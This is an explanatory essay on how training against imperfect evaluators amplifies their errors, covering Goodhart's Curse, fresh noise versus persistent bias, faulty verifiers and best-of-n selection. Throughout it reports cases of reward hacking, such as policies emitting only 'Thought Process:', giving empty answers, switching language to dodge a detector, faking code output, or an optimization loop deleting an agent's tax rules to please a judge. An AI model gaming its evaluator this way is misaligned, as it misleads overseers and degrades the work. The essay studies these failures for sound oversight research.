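# How optimization pressure turns an evaluator's honest mistakes into worst-case ones

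## The evaluator, the policy and the argument

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly by having a person, or a program standing in for a person, score their outputs. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more common. Every scorer makes mistakes, most of them innocent. For example, a tired reader may miss a wrong step in a proof, or a test suite may leave out the one case in which a program fails. A well-known argument in AI safety holds that training on the scores makes such mistakes matter more, because it favors any output that scores high, including those that do so by mistake. A mistake that was rare before training can therefore become common afterwards, as if an opponent had chosen where to put it. Writers on AI alignment call a version of this argument Goodhart's Curse, and Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* extends it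 to every kind of optimization, hostile or not.

### How judgements steer training

The *policy* is the AI system being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. The *evaluator* is the person, or the model trained on people's judgements, whose scores guide that training. An evaluator is an *overseer* if safety depends on its judgement.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the classic version of this method into three steps. First, developers take a model that can only continue text and train it on example questions and answers until it follows instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives any output a single number. Usually a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better and by how much; scores for single answers, say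 from 1 to 5, are less common. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, because the rater only compares it with one alternative and both may be wrong. In the last step, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

Some training does not use human comparisons. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer against an answer key, or runs the generated code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Other setups use a language model as the judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the errors these automatic evaluators make. Such errors are convenient to study when the right answer is known, because they can be counted.

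Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy itself alone: it draws n outputs and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. What reaches the user has changed all the same. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n both exert *optimization pressure*, in that they move the system's outputs away from its starting behaviour and towards high scores. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

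$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{y}p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where q(y) is the probability of the output y under the starting policy and p(y) its probability under the optimized one. The fraction is how many times likelier the output has become. The divergence is the average of the logarithms of these fractions, with each output counted as often as the optimized policy gives it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If every output the optimized policy gives had become ten times likelier than before, the divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

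In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculated the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. They also found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so divergence can be used to compare amounts of pressure only within one method. Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, which keeps the policy near its starting point.

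### True quality and false approval

*True quality* is how good an output is by the standard the evaluator ought to apply. When that standard is human judgement at its best, nobody observes true quality directly. Gao and his co-authors therefore used a large reward model in place of the human, trained smaller models on its labels, and treated its scores as the truth. They acknowledged that this leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they want, and gave the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

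The raters who approved of that hand made a *benign error*, an unintentional mistake that nobody deliberately placed where it would help or harm a policy. It was also a *false approval*, a high score for a bad output. Care alone does not prevent such errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check model-written summaries still missed over half of the critical errors.

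Now suppose a far better reviewer, careful and honest, who gives top marks to only one bad answer in every 1,000 outputs of the untrained model. Suppose she also gives top marks to 99 good answers in the same 1,000. If a policy learned to give only top-marked answers, in their original proportions, it would fool her once in 100 outputs instead of once in 1,000, although she judged answers exactly as before. Training is not guaranteed to keep those proportions, either. If the policy drifted towards the kind of answer that fooled her, the share of bad answers could rise much further while every output still earned top marks.

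The error rate of one in 1,000 therefore applies to a particular population of outputs. The *reference distribution* is the one on which someone measured the error rate, here the outputs of the untrained model. The *induced distribution* is what reaches the evaluator after optimization. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the same distinction for debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue before a judge and some of the questions go to a human. People might err on only a small fraction of the questions they normally receive, but skilled debaters could still steer the argument towards strange questions, most of which people would get wrong. After training, anyone can sample the induced distribution by running the trained system, but this doesn't show which of the sampled judgements are mistaken. The post treats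 any bound on the error rate as an assumption, whichever distribution it refers to.

### The argument

With these terms the argument takes the form of five premises and a conclusion.

1. Some of the evaluator's errors persist: the same output, or one like it, would fool the evaluator again.
2. Selecting outputs for their scores raises the share of these errors.
3. The errors that selection favours are costly in true quality.
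4. Training can reach them: the policy gives such outputs, or can learn to give them, often enough for selection to act.
5. Nothing in training separates false approvals from real successes.

An error rate measured before optimization therefore gives no assurance about the evaluator's accuracy afterwards, and anyone who relies on the evaluator should treat its errors as if an opponent had placed them.

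The conclusion makes two claims, and the second needs more support. The first is that the assurance is unwarranted, which requires only that nobody can rule out the premises in the case at hand. The second is that we should reason as if an opponent had placed the errors, but not knowing where errors will fall does not show that they will fall in the worst place. Someone could accept that the reviewer's record no longer provides that assurance and still expect her to be right most of the time.

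Almost everyone accepts that evaluators make some persistent errors, but people dispute how much of the total error is persistent and how much is noise that varies between judgements and averages out. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors even under procedures meant to help people check systems more capable than themselves. It also matters whether the errors are false approvals or false rejections. On one set of mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Its errors may well recur every time, but they were all false rejections.

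The premise that selection raises the share of errors is more contested. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when it holds for an idealized training process that moves smoothly in the direction of higher reward. They sort outputs into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, and ask whether errors make up a growing share of what the evaluator accepts. This depends on two effects. First, accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their current share, which never lowers that share and usually raises it. Second, the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour either accepted errors or correct answers over the other. If they favour correct answers strongly enough, the share of errors falls. The premise can therefore hold at one stage of training and fail at another.

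In one real case, the share of false approvals seems not to have grown. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines unit tests that accidentally pass wrong programs because they cover too few cases. The wrong programs read as honest attempts and contain no trick that a policy could learn and repeat. According to Gupta and Joshi, the leaks inflated the reward during training, but the weight of false approvals did not increase over 800 training steps and accuracy on fresh problems did not suffer. The case also counts against the premise about cost, because only about half of the programs that passed the leaky tests but failed stricter ones turned out, on inspection, to be wrong.

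Other evidence supports the claim that the errors are harmful. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes how a policy trained against a judge with no answer key can learn to make incorrect answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The harm also depends on how far selection goes. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, moderate pressure on a flawed evaluator still improved the true score, which fell only later.

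Whether training can reach an evaluator's errors depends partly on the policy, so a later policy may easily find a mistake that an earlier one never found. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model when the helper supplies its training signal, and that the likelihood also depends on the system's abilities and computing resources. One experiment that Gupta and Joshi review supports the view that the policy matters. The researchers first trained six models on examples of which 1.2% contained cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two models from the Qwen family took up cheating and their real performance collapsed, while the other four, including a Llama model of similar size, cheated little or not at all.

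There is something close to a proof of the last premise. Moya and colleagues imagine a complete log of training, with every prompt, output, score and parameter, and compare a world where every answer the evaluator accepted is correct with one where some are wrong. The evaluator gives the same scores in both, so training runs the same way and leaves the same log. An alarm that uses only the log therefore goes off equally often in both worlds and can't distinguish them. For the same reason, no correction based only on the log is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer, because a change that helps in one world does harm in a world where the right and wrong answers are swapped.

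These results assume, for simplicity, that the evaluator never rejects a correct answer. The difficulty comes from a second assumption, that the scores are the only information about correctness in training. This holds for a policy trained on scores alone, but developers can add other information. Moya and colleagues propose audits, which reveal whether some accepted answers are truly correct, and show that a correction built on audits can reduce errors and increase correct answers at the same time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes another approach, in which a second model criticises each solution before the judge rules on it, so that the reward reflects objections the judge might have missed. Critics can fairly reply that the argument does not apply to a developer who uses independent checks, at least to the extent that the checks are reliable.

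### Malice and imitation

The argument does not require a malicious evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise the agent's agreement with an automatic judge. A bug had reversed one label in the judge's data, so the judge counted a false alarm when the agent correctly flagged missing tax clauses. The loop then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job. Nobody had planted the bug, and in a single evaluation it would have caused one wrong mark. *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* tests a deliberately hostile evaluator separately from a reward model that is merely weak. The policy need not be malicious either. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect optimization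 to concentrate mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even when no system is scheming.

The argument is about training a policy to score well, which differs from training it to copy people. A model trained on demonstrations learns to reproduce answers that people wrote. If those people go wrong once in 1,000 answers, a faithful imitator goes wrong about as often, and an imitator can even do better than its source. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) notes that when a strong model learns from a weaker one, the student avoids some of the teacher's errors, though not all. When training selects for scores, the policy writes its own answers, and the evaluator only determines which of them to reinforce. A reviewer who gave top marks to one bad answer in 1,000 might never have written that answer herself. How often the policy gives that answer after training depends on how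 well the answer scores and how easily the policy can produce it, so it can appear more often than the reviewer's own rate of error.

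## Which mistakes can be exploited: fresh noise, persistent error and bias

The argument's first premise is that some of the evaluator's errors persist. Suppose a rater gives 8 out of 10 to an essay that deserves 5. She may have been distracted and would probably give a different mark tomorrow. This is *fresh noise*. Or she may have misread an ambiguous sentence and would misread it the same way again, though we couldn't predict her marks on other essays from that mistake. This error is *persistent* but has no pattern. Or she may like confident prose and give extra marks to every essay that has it. This is *systematic bias*, a persistent error with a pattern that someone could describe.

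We could find out which it was by asking her to mark the same essay again, and then to mark other confident essays. Fresh noise changes at the second reading. A persistent error with no pattern recurs on the same essay but not on the others, while a bias recurs on all the confident ones.

A deterministic checking program gives the same verdict every time it sees the same answer, so all its errors persist. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker with a clear bias: it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Language models used as judges may vary between readings, but different models tend to make the same mistakes. In one study in the survey, nine leading models polled together were worth only about two independent votes. Adding judges of the same kind therefore removes much less error than adding independent ones would.

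### Why fresh noise averages out

Suppose two answers to the same question, A and B, have true qualities of 7 and 6. Each time the rater reads either answer, she adds or subtracts 3 marks at random, with equal chances, so A scores 10 or 4 and B scores 9 or 3. Each answer's marks still average to its true quality. In a single comparison, B wins a quarter of the time, when A gets 4 and B gets 9. If the rater marks each answer 100 times, A has the higher average with a probability of about 99%. A policy trained on these marks gets contradictory signals and needs more of them, but in the long run they favour the better answer.

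Now suppose that her error varies randomly from answer to answer but stays the same each time she rereads one. If A loses 3 marks and B gains 3, A scores 4 and B scores 9 every time, and further readings only add to the apparent evidence for B, the worse answer. Her errors still cancel across many answers, so she is no more generous overall than before, and an audit of her average mark would find nothing wrong.

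In general, the score of an output y at judgement t is

$$s_t(y)=q(y)+b(y)+\varepsilon_t,$$

where q(y) is the true quality, b(y) is the error that recurs whenever the rater judges y, and ε is the fresh noise, which averages zero. The average score is q(y) + b(y), so fresh noise has no influence on which output scores best on average. Persistent error changes the winner if a worse output gains more in b than it lacks in q. In the example B gains 6 marks on A through error and lacks only 1 in quality.

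Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, divide feedback in the same way and prove what follows for a learner that chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of actions. If the action with the best average score is not truly the best, a learner that does well by the scores ends up choosing it almost every time and loses the same amount of true quality each time. If that action is truly 1 mark worse than the best one, the loss after 10,000 choices is close to 10,000 marks. They call b "systematic bias", but the proof only requires the error to recur, so it also covers recurring errors that follow no pattern.

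Errors that follow a pattern are easier for a policy to learn. If an evaluator favors confident prose, a policy can score higher by writing confidently on every subject, including subjects that never came up in training. A policy that writes long essays gains little from an error without a pattern, such as one misread sentence, because it may never write the same essay twice. Patternless errors are dangerous mainly where a policy can return to the same outputs, for example when it chooses among a few short answers or meets the same questions many times.

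### How fresh noise becomes persistent

Fresh noise averages out only if raters keep judging the same answers. Usually a rater judges each pair of answers once, and the developers store her verdict. If she chose wrongly because she was distracted, training repeats her mistake every time it uses that verdict. A reward model fitted to such verdicts gives the same output the same score every time, so any noise it learned from them becomes persistent error.

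The more verdicts on similar answers a reward model can average over, the less of the rater's noise becomes persistent error. If the rater's noise is 3 marks, averaging over 25 similar answers leaves an error of about 3/√25 = 0.6 marks, while a single verdict leaves all 3. The error is therefore largest where labels are sparse, and a policy under optimization pressure tends to move towards outputs unlike those the raters labelled.

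Statisticians know the same problem from holdout sets, the data they put aside to test a model after fitting it. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied it as *adaptive data analysis*. The usual guarantees for a holdout set require the analyst to choose all the tests before seeing any results. An analyst who uses earlier results to choose the next test gradually fits the chance features of that set, even with the best intentions. In the same year Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described how this happens on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions, which rank entries by their score on a hidden set.

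Suppose, for example, that the hidden set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 sheets of random answers. A random sheet gets 500 answers right on average, usually give or take 30. The contestant keeps the 100 or so sheets that scored above 500, which average about 513 because of luck alone. He then makes a new sheet using the majority answer to each question among the sheets he kept. Each of those sheets has about a 51.3% chance of being right on any given question, but the majority of 100 such votes has about a 60% chance, so the new sheet scores about 600. With 2,000 random sheets instead of 200, the same method would score nearly 790. On questions outside the hidden set, both majority-vote sheets would get about half the answers right.

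The score climbs because the organisers marked every sheet on the same 1,000 questions, so a sheet that did well by chance would do just as well if it were marked again. If they had drawn new questions for each submission, the sheets above 500 would have had no advantage next time, and the majority sheet would have scored about 500. Both groups of researchers proposed releasing less information. Dwork and colleagues added noise to the holdout's answers, and Blum and Hardt had the leaderboard report a new score only when it clearly beat the contestant's previous best.

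A reward model's errors, like the hidden set's, are fixed before the policy starts to query it, and a policy in training may query it far more than 200 times. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model, unlike an answer key, pools information across similar outputs. But it shows that honest, unbiased measurement doesn't protect against exploitation if the same measurement guides every step.

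### The dispute over label noise

Frozen errors are not always harmful, since neural networks often learn well from badly labelled data. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on data in which randomly labelled examples far outnumbered correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network classified over 90% of the test digits correctly after training with 100 random labels for every clean one. On two harder sets of photographs, networks reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels per clean one, and 70% on ImageNet with five.

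The network can still learn because random labels are sometimes right and otherwise disagree with each other. Among 100 random labels for images of a 3, about ten will be "3" and about ten will be each of the other digits. Adding one clean label gives "3" about eleven labels, against ten for each other digit. Over thousands of images this small surplus adds up, while the effects of the wrong labels roughly cancel. The noise slows learning, so the network needs more data. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

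Zack M. Davis uses this result in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about advanced AI. The pessimist argues that human raters' mistakes will push training towards systems that tailor their behaviour to the rating process. The optimist asks why, if classifiers tolerate twenty noisy labels for each correct one, biased ratings should lead to human extinction rather than a slightly worse system. She complains that the data and the thought experiment support opposite conclusions, and she cannot tell which one applies.

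A reader answered by quoting item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2022. Yudkowsky holds that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns to predict ratings accurately must also learn to predict those errors, including the high ratings given to outputs that provoke them. He adds that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized the ratings would kill the raters.

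Rolnick and colleagues' data give some support to the claim about learning. In a further experiment, they used twenty noisy labels per clean one and made some wrong digits more likely than others. Accuracy stayed near its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one. It then fell to roughly one half, as one would expect if the network gave each of two equally common labels half the time. The robustness therefore depends on the right label being the most common. Yudkowsky is concerned with questions that people usually answer wrongly, and on those a network that learns the most common label will learn the mistake.

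This experiment could have missed the effects of a regular, predictable error because its test counted only the network's first choice. A wrong label that appeared often, though less often than the right one, was such an error, and it did little harm to the test results. Suppose 45% of the images of a 1 are labeled "7" and the rest are labeled correctly. A network that learned this mistake perfectly would give "7" a probability of 45% and still output "1", so the test would not register the error. A policy, however, is trained on the reward model's score itself. If raters approve 40% of bad answers that sound confident and 10% of bad answers that do not, the reward model will score the confident ones higher, and a policy that cannot find a good answer will gain by sounding confident.

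The main problem with the optimist's comparison is that learning from noisy labels differs from optimizing against a noisy scorer. A classifier's test images come from a fixed collection, and its accuracy is an average over all of them. If it misreads 9% of digits, nothing makes those digits more common. But a drawing program that earns a reward whenever the classifier reads its picture as a 7 chooses which pictures the classifier sees. It can settle on a scribble that the classifier misreads, however rare such scribbles are in the test collection. Rolnick and colleagues also excluded such cases by assuming that the wrong labels come from a random process, not an adversary, and that the noise can depend on the true digit but not on the individual image.

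Whether the optimist is right therefore depends more on what networks learn from wrong labels than on how well they tolerate them. The discussion under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* uses a distinction from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano between a system that labels a video by predicting what a person would call it and one that labels it by modelling what is in the video. If a video shows only a written offer of $100 for the label "apple", the first system may answer "apple", and a powerful search for videos that score as apples would find such offers. The optimist's side holds that which kind of system training produces is an empirical question, which an argument about perfect learning and perfect maximization cannot answer. That seems a fair reply to the extreme conclusion, but ordinary bias remains a problem, because a policy can exploit a rater's weakness for confident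 prose without maximizing anything perfectly.

### Reinforcement learning with faulty verifiers

Researchers have tested these distinctions directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards by adding chosen kinds of error to a correct verifier and comparing the results.

Purely random errors are the easiest to analyse. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, at random. A wrong answer then earns 0.2 on average and a correct one 0.7. Writing a for the rate of false approvals and r for the rate of false rejections, the gap is

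$$J=1-a-r,$$

here 0.5 instead of the 1 that a perfect verifier would give. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows in an idealized model of training that everything depends on the sign of J. While J is positive, wrong answers die out, only more slowly. At zero the verifier gives no direction, and below zero wrong answers take over.

If only the error rates matter, a developer who knows them can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. One replaces each reward R with (R − a)/J. In the example, an acceptance becomes 1.6 and a rejection −0.4, so correct answers again average 1 and wrong answers 0. The other reweights the training signal and needs only the rate of false rejections. Both improved results in the paper's tests with artificial and real verifier errors.

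Training often tolerates a lot of randomness. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that reversed the reward on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% without errors. Each reversed question stayed reversed, so the errors were persistent rather than fresh, but they followed no pattern. They did little damage, presumably because nothing learned from one reversed question helped on another. But the theory does not always hold. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4.

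Even fresh noise can lower the final accuracy if developers penalize KL divergence. Suppose the penalty is 0.25 times the divergence and the policy starts with 20% correct answers. Under a perfect verifier, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁴, or about 55, raising accuracy to 93%. With J at 0.5, the multiplier falls to e², or about 7.4, and accuracy reaches only 65%. The noise never makes a wrong answer score better than a correct one, but it weakens the reward while the penalty stays the same. In experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, Gupta and Joshi found reported losses from random errors ranging from 0.2 to 30.7 points, although other features of the set-up may explain part of this.

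Even rewards unrelated to correctness have sometimes raised scores. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the same set of mathematics problems, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the Qwen model had seen the problems before, because it could complete more than half of them when given the first 60% of the text. The result is therefore weak evidence about noise in general, but it suggests caution about noise experiments that rely on this model and benchmark.

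Patterned errors produce different results. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the true answer is always known. With a perfect verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed this progress, as did systematic false rejections, even extreme ones. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

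Systematic false approvals were worse. In one version, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, so training no longer rewarded more exact answers and the models' accuracy stalled. In another version, the verifier accepted any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly put it in front of ordinary reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a perfect verifier. When the word was "python", they learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell below 1%.

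Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is how much better or worse the outputs containing it are, by the true standard, than other attempts at the same question. Training plateaued when a common trigger went with good work and collapsed when it went with bad work. Rare triggers that went with bad work tended to disappear before training could exploit them, because correct answers were becoming more common at the same time. The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. When the researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start but the outcome was worse, probably because the lopsided range taught the models to over- or underestimate.

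A verifier's error pattern can be harder to exploit when it is partly random. Gupta and Joshi note that the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Such a verifier gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer with the trigger an average of 0.5, so the models still get more reward for answering correctly.

These were artificial errors on one arithmetic task, but real judges have failed in similar ways. One language model judge tended to approve answers that opened with phrases typical of careful reasoning, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. The judge had this weakness in all ten runs, so the weakness's persistence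 alone did not determine whether training collapsed.

Some errors lie between noise and an exploitable pattern. In another experiment in the survey, researchers replaced correct entries in the answer key with mistakes that the model tended to make. No single trick worked on every question, but each bad entry rewarded a particular wrong answer that the model was already likely to give. The drop in performance grew steadily, from 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was. Cai and colleagues' correction for false rejections failed here, even when given the true error rates, because it treats every wrong answer as equally likely to pass.

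The leaky test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* are a milder natural example. Their errors persisted across models. If a programming task's tests accepted wrong programs from one family of models, they tended to accept them from the others too, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75. But the suites still accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones, so J was positive, which would explain why the share of false approvals did not grow. In one of the three families, it appeared to shrink.

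## How selection raises the share of mistakes

Persistent errors damage training only if selection makes them more common, and the argument's second premise is that it does. Decision analysts described the basic effect before language models existed, for companies that choose among a few investments.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company estimates the value of three projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the company should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. In their example, all three projects are worth zero, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the company overestimates its chosen project by 0.85 on average. With 30 projects, the average overestimate would be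 about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The choice itself causes the disappointment. An overestimated project is more likely to win than an underestimated one, so the company acts mostly on its overestimates. Real differences between the projects weaken the effect, because a project can then win by being better. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that if the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the company picks the best project 73% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54. At two standard deviations, it picks the best project 92% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.21. An error in the original paper's simulation had put the disappointment at only 0.22 and 0.05.

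An evaluator's scores are estimates of true quality, so the same curse applies to the highest-scoring of n outputs, and its score tends to be too high. If the evaluator scores each output only once, random noise that changes with each scoring is enough to cause this. A second score for the winner would then be right on average, whereas an error that the evaluator repeats on the same output would inflate the second score too.

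Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what the company expected before the analysis. This lowers high estimates, especially unreliable ones. If the company expected the same of every project and all its estimates are equally reliable, each estimate moves the same fraction of the way toward that expectation, so the company still chooses the same project but with a more modest forecast.

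The remedy can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard error of $2. Five other actions would each lose $20, but their estimates have a standard error of $100. Anyone who takes the highest of the ten estimates will choose a losing action about nine times in ten. An evaluator, too, probably judges familiar kinds of output more reliably than strange ones. Selection for high scores then favours the kinds she judges least reliably, even if she is no more generous to them on average.

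### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Arbital's example of the law is IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code, making line count an even worse guide to their productivity. In AI, the curse means that a system searching for high scores will tend to find outputs whose scores exceed their quality.

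Arbital predicts that the problem will grow as systems become more capable, because they will search more options. It also doubts that the Bayesian remedy would still work in such a search. The remedy works only if the size of the likely errors is known, and a wide search would tend to find the options whose likely errors were underestimated.

*Optimization Amplifies* shows how quickly a search turns rare events into near certainties. Garrabrant considers many independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (He gives 0.006%, which also counts draws below −4.) The largest of 10,000 draws has a 27% chance of exceeding 4, the largest of 100,000 has a 96% chance, and the largest of a million almost certainly exceeds it.

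Selection acts on the evaluator's score, which includes true quality as well as error. If those draws were errors and selection acted on them alone, enormous errors would be routine. Arbital acknowledges that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and credits Garrabrant with a case in which selection still works well. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs then scores about 4.6 above average, half from quality and half from error. Its score is badly inflated, but the output is still much better than a typical one. The outcome can be worse if very large errors are more common than the normal distribution implies.

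The curse therefore implies that the winner's score is probably too high, but not that the winner is probably bad. How often selection picks a false approval depends on how common false approvals and good answers are, and on which of them score higher.

### When false approvals tie with good answers

Many evaluators have a highest mark that they give to everything they fully approve. A program passes all its tests, or an answer gets 10 out of 10. Let e be the share of a policy's outputs that are bad but get the top mark, and p the share that are good and get it. If best-of-n breaks ties at random and finds at least one output with the top mark, the output it selects is bad with a probability of

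$$\frac{e}{e+p}.$$

The careful reviewer introduced earlier gave top marks to one bad output and 99 good ones in every 1,000, so she would approve a bad output in 1% of such selections. If she remains just as careful but the tasks get harder, e stays at 0.1% while p falls.

| Good outputs with the top mark (p) | Chance that a selected top-marked output is bad | Draws needed for an even chance of finding any top mark |
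|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7 |
| 1% | 9% | 63 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 347 |
| 0.01% | 91% | 630 |

On the hardest tasks, nine out of ten top marks go to bad outputs. A short search rarely reveals this, because with p at 0.01%, only about one in 90 searches of ten draws finds a top mark. The rest end with an output that the reviewer marked down. A long search usually finds a top mark, but that mark is usually a false approval.

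Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula for a system that picks at random among the outputs its evaluator accepts and gives up if there are none. Its probability of success after n draws is

$$\frac{p}{e+p}\left(1-(1-e-p)^n\right).$$

The part in brackets is the chance of finding anything acceptable, which approaches 1 as n grows. The fraction is the upper limit on the chance of success, however many draws are made. In the last row of the table, the chance of success never exceeds 9%.

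Programmers run into this ceiling when they let a model rewrite a program until it passes its tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the standard tests for a set of programming tasks as the evaluator and a much larger set of tests as the truth. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. The share of wrong programs among those that passed also rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the last. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later successes come mostly from hard tasks, where p is low. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right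 one does good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the same rise in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker passed one, and asked human experts to examine a sample of the passing solutions. The experts judged 28% of the solutions wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. They also had two language models re-examine the solutions. Both found the same upward trend, but at each level one reported about half as many errors as the experts and the other about a quarter. Auditing the selected outputs with either model would therefore have revealed the trend but greatly underestimated the error rate.

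The ceiling depends on p as well as e, which helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. Iyengar reports that wrong programs from stronger models pass the tests more often, with 1.5% passing for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from stronger models are wrong less often. Iyengar presents his result as a replication of theirs, but he divided by the number of wrong programs, while they divided by the number of passing programs. The findings can both hold because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of its programs right and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 3% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a weak model gets 10% right and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

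Extra judges help only if they reduce e relative to p. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges, comparing a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge. On science questions, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones, which raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points. On mathematics problems, it accepted 5% more wrong answers and only 3% more right ones, and the success rate barely changed. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote is more likely than a single verdict to accept such answers.

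### When false approvals score higher

Now suppose that every false approval scores above every good answer. This could happen if the evaluator rewards a confident manner and a wrong answer can be more confident than an honest right one. Best-of-n then selects a false approval whenever at least one appears among its n draws, which happens with a probability of

$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

With e at 0.1%, this probability is 1% for 10 draws, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. Best-of-10,000 would therefore almost always return a bad answer, even if the policy gave good answers 90% of the time.

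A tiny difference in score can separate this result from the tie. *Optimization Amplifies* illustrates this with random numbers between 0 and 1. Someone who draws ten of them and keeps the one furthest from 0.499 will end up with a number near 0 or near 1, about equally often, and changing the target to 0.501 makes almost no difference. With a very large number of draws, the number furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly close to 1, because 1 is 0.501 away and 0 is only 0.499 away. If the target is 0.501 instead, the result is almost certainly close to 0.

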